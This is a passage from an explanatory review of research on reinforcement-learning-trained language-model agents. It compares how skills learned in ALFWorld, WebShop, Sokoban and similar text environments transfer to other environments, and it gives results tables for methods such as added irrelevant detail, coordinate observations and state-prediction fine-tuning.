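In both studies, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance in the training environment. One of Liu and colleagues' agents went from 25.8% to 73.0% on ALFWorld tasks it hadn't trained on, so it had learned more than the answers to its training tasks. Similarly, when Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on easy WebShop tasks, its success on hard ones rose from 17.4% to 77.5%.

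The agents transferred poorly to other environments. On average, Xi and colleagues' agents gained 51 points (smaller model) and 41 points (larger model) in the training environment, but only about 3 points elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' agents mostly got worse elsewhere. After training on ALFWorld, one agent's success rate on WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.2%, although the larger Qwen model's rose from 28.6% to 34.3%.

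The starting models may explain part of this difference. Liu and colleagues had already given theirs some practice on WebShop because the original Llama model almost never succeeded at it, so later training could erase a recently learned skill. Such forgetting would involve neither a misleading cue nor a generalisation gap in the sense used for CoinRun.

Some skills did transfer. Before training, the Qwen agent tended to paste the whole shopping request into WebShop's search box. After training on SearchQA, it searched for the key details, and its WebShop score rose from 28.6% to 47.1%. But an agent trained on ALFWorld and then tested on SearchQA repeated nearly identical searches and failed, like the agent that kept guessing the same item of clothing.

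Xi and colleagues got better results when they trained agents in several environments. Training on WebShop and then TextCraft gave a TextCraft score of 82.5%, against 80.9% for TextCraft alone, and left the WebShop score almost unchanged at 86.3%. Training on all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, also produced good scores. This shows that agents can learn several environments without much forgetting, but it doesn't test transfer to new environments, because the agents had trained on all five.

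### Adding irrelevant detail to the text

Liu and colleagues noticed that agents trained on Sokoban and SciWorld kept more of their ability in other environments than agents trained on ALFWorld, although ALFWorld looks more realistic. Sokoban and SciWorld require long plans, and their observations are about twice as long as ALFWorld's. With only four environments, many other differences could explain the ranking, so the researchers changed the observations directly.

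Researchers added sentences that didn't affect the task to about half of the training episodes. ALFWorld agents read about extra household objects such as a cracked bowl, WebShop agents saw advertisements and unsuitable products, and Sokoban agents read about rubble beyond the walls. The rules, rewards and correct actions stayed the same.

The table shows the average success rate, in percent, across the environments the agent did not train in. Both starting models had trained on WebShop. The second had also received SFT on examples from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop.

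| Starting model | Training environment | Before training | After training | With added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 14.6 | 17.5 |
| first | WebShop | 19.2 | 11.8 | 14.4 |
| first | Sokoban | 30.1 | 17.8 | 23.0 |
| second | ALFWorld | 23.5 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| second | WebShop | 18.0 | 13.3 | 17.7 |
| second | Sokoban | 26.1 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

The added detail improved the average in every row and 11 of the 15 individual transfer scores. It had little effect on performance in the training environment. But 14 of the 15 transfer scores were still below the starting model's, so the method reduced the damage from training without producing new skills elsewhere. Some of the improvements are only about a point and could be due to chance.

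The proposed mechanism is that the agent has to pick out the relevant facts from text that keeps changing, so it relies less on patterns specific to one environment. But the added irrelevant sentences also make the observations longer, which might help for other reasons. Adding the same sentences every time would show whether the variety matters or just the length. Too much added text made the tasks hard to learn.

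The SFT examples also protected some skills while making others easier to lose. After training on Sokoban, the first model's WebShop score fell by 56%, but the second model's fell by only 11%. The SFT examples didn't include Sokoban, and when both models trained on WebShop, the second model's Sokoban score fell from 14.1% to 9.0%, while the first model's stayed almost the same.

### Missing knowledge and unfamiliar commands

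An agent may fail at Sokoban because it can't interpret the board, which the environment often presents as rows of symbols. In *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used perplexity to measure how unfamiliar such text was to a small Qwen model. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Each square can hold one of seven symbols, so random guessing among them would give a perplexity of 7. The model's perplexity was 164, and adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals reduced it to about 20.

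The coordinates also helped a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, without any training. Its success rate on the same Sokoban puzzles rose from 45.8% to 55.1%. Liu and colleagues similarly found that their Llama model learned Sokoban only after they replaced the grid of symbols with coordinates.

Chen and colleagues then taught their agents how the environment works before training them with rewards. As it played, an agent described the current state and predicted the next one. The researchers replaced its descriptions and predictions with the true states and used the corrected records for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The table shows the small Qwen model's Sokoban results in percent.

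| Training | Success in one attempt | At least one success in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16.3 | 47.3 |
| reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 |
| reinforcement learning with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 |
| SFT on states, then reinforcement learning with coordinates | 59.8 | 69.5 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made single attempts more successful but lowered the chance that at least one of eight attempts would succeed, which suggests that the attempts had become too alike. Narrow exploration could therefore be another cause, as in the mazes. The improvement from coordinates and state prediction suggests that the agent had lacked the knowledge needed to explore well. Supervised fine-tuning helped here, and attributing the original failure to memorised levels would be misleading.

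An agent that understands the task can still have trouble with the form of the commands. In the version of ALFWorld that Xi and colleagues used, every invalid command gets the reply "Nothing happens", so the agent can't tell whether its plan or its wording was wrong. They believe this is one reason skills from other environments rarely transferred to it.

BabyAI, by contrast, gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step. After training on it, the larger Qwen model's WebShop score fell from 28.6% to 10.3%, which Xi and colleagues attribute to dependence on the list. But the smaller model's WebShop score rose from 15.3% to 28.4% after the same training, so this explanation is incomplete at best. Training agents on BabyAI with the list hidden would test the explanation.

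Liu and colleagues also trained agents to give commands without first writing out their reasoning. This raised one agent's success on ALFWorld from 73.0% to 77.0%, but its WebShop score fell from 15.2% to 0.8%. They conclude that written reasoning discourages shallow habits that work only in the training environment. The agent could also have scored near zero because it no longer wrote valid WebShop commands. Counting its rejected commands would help distinguish the two explanations.
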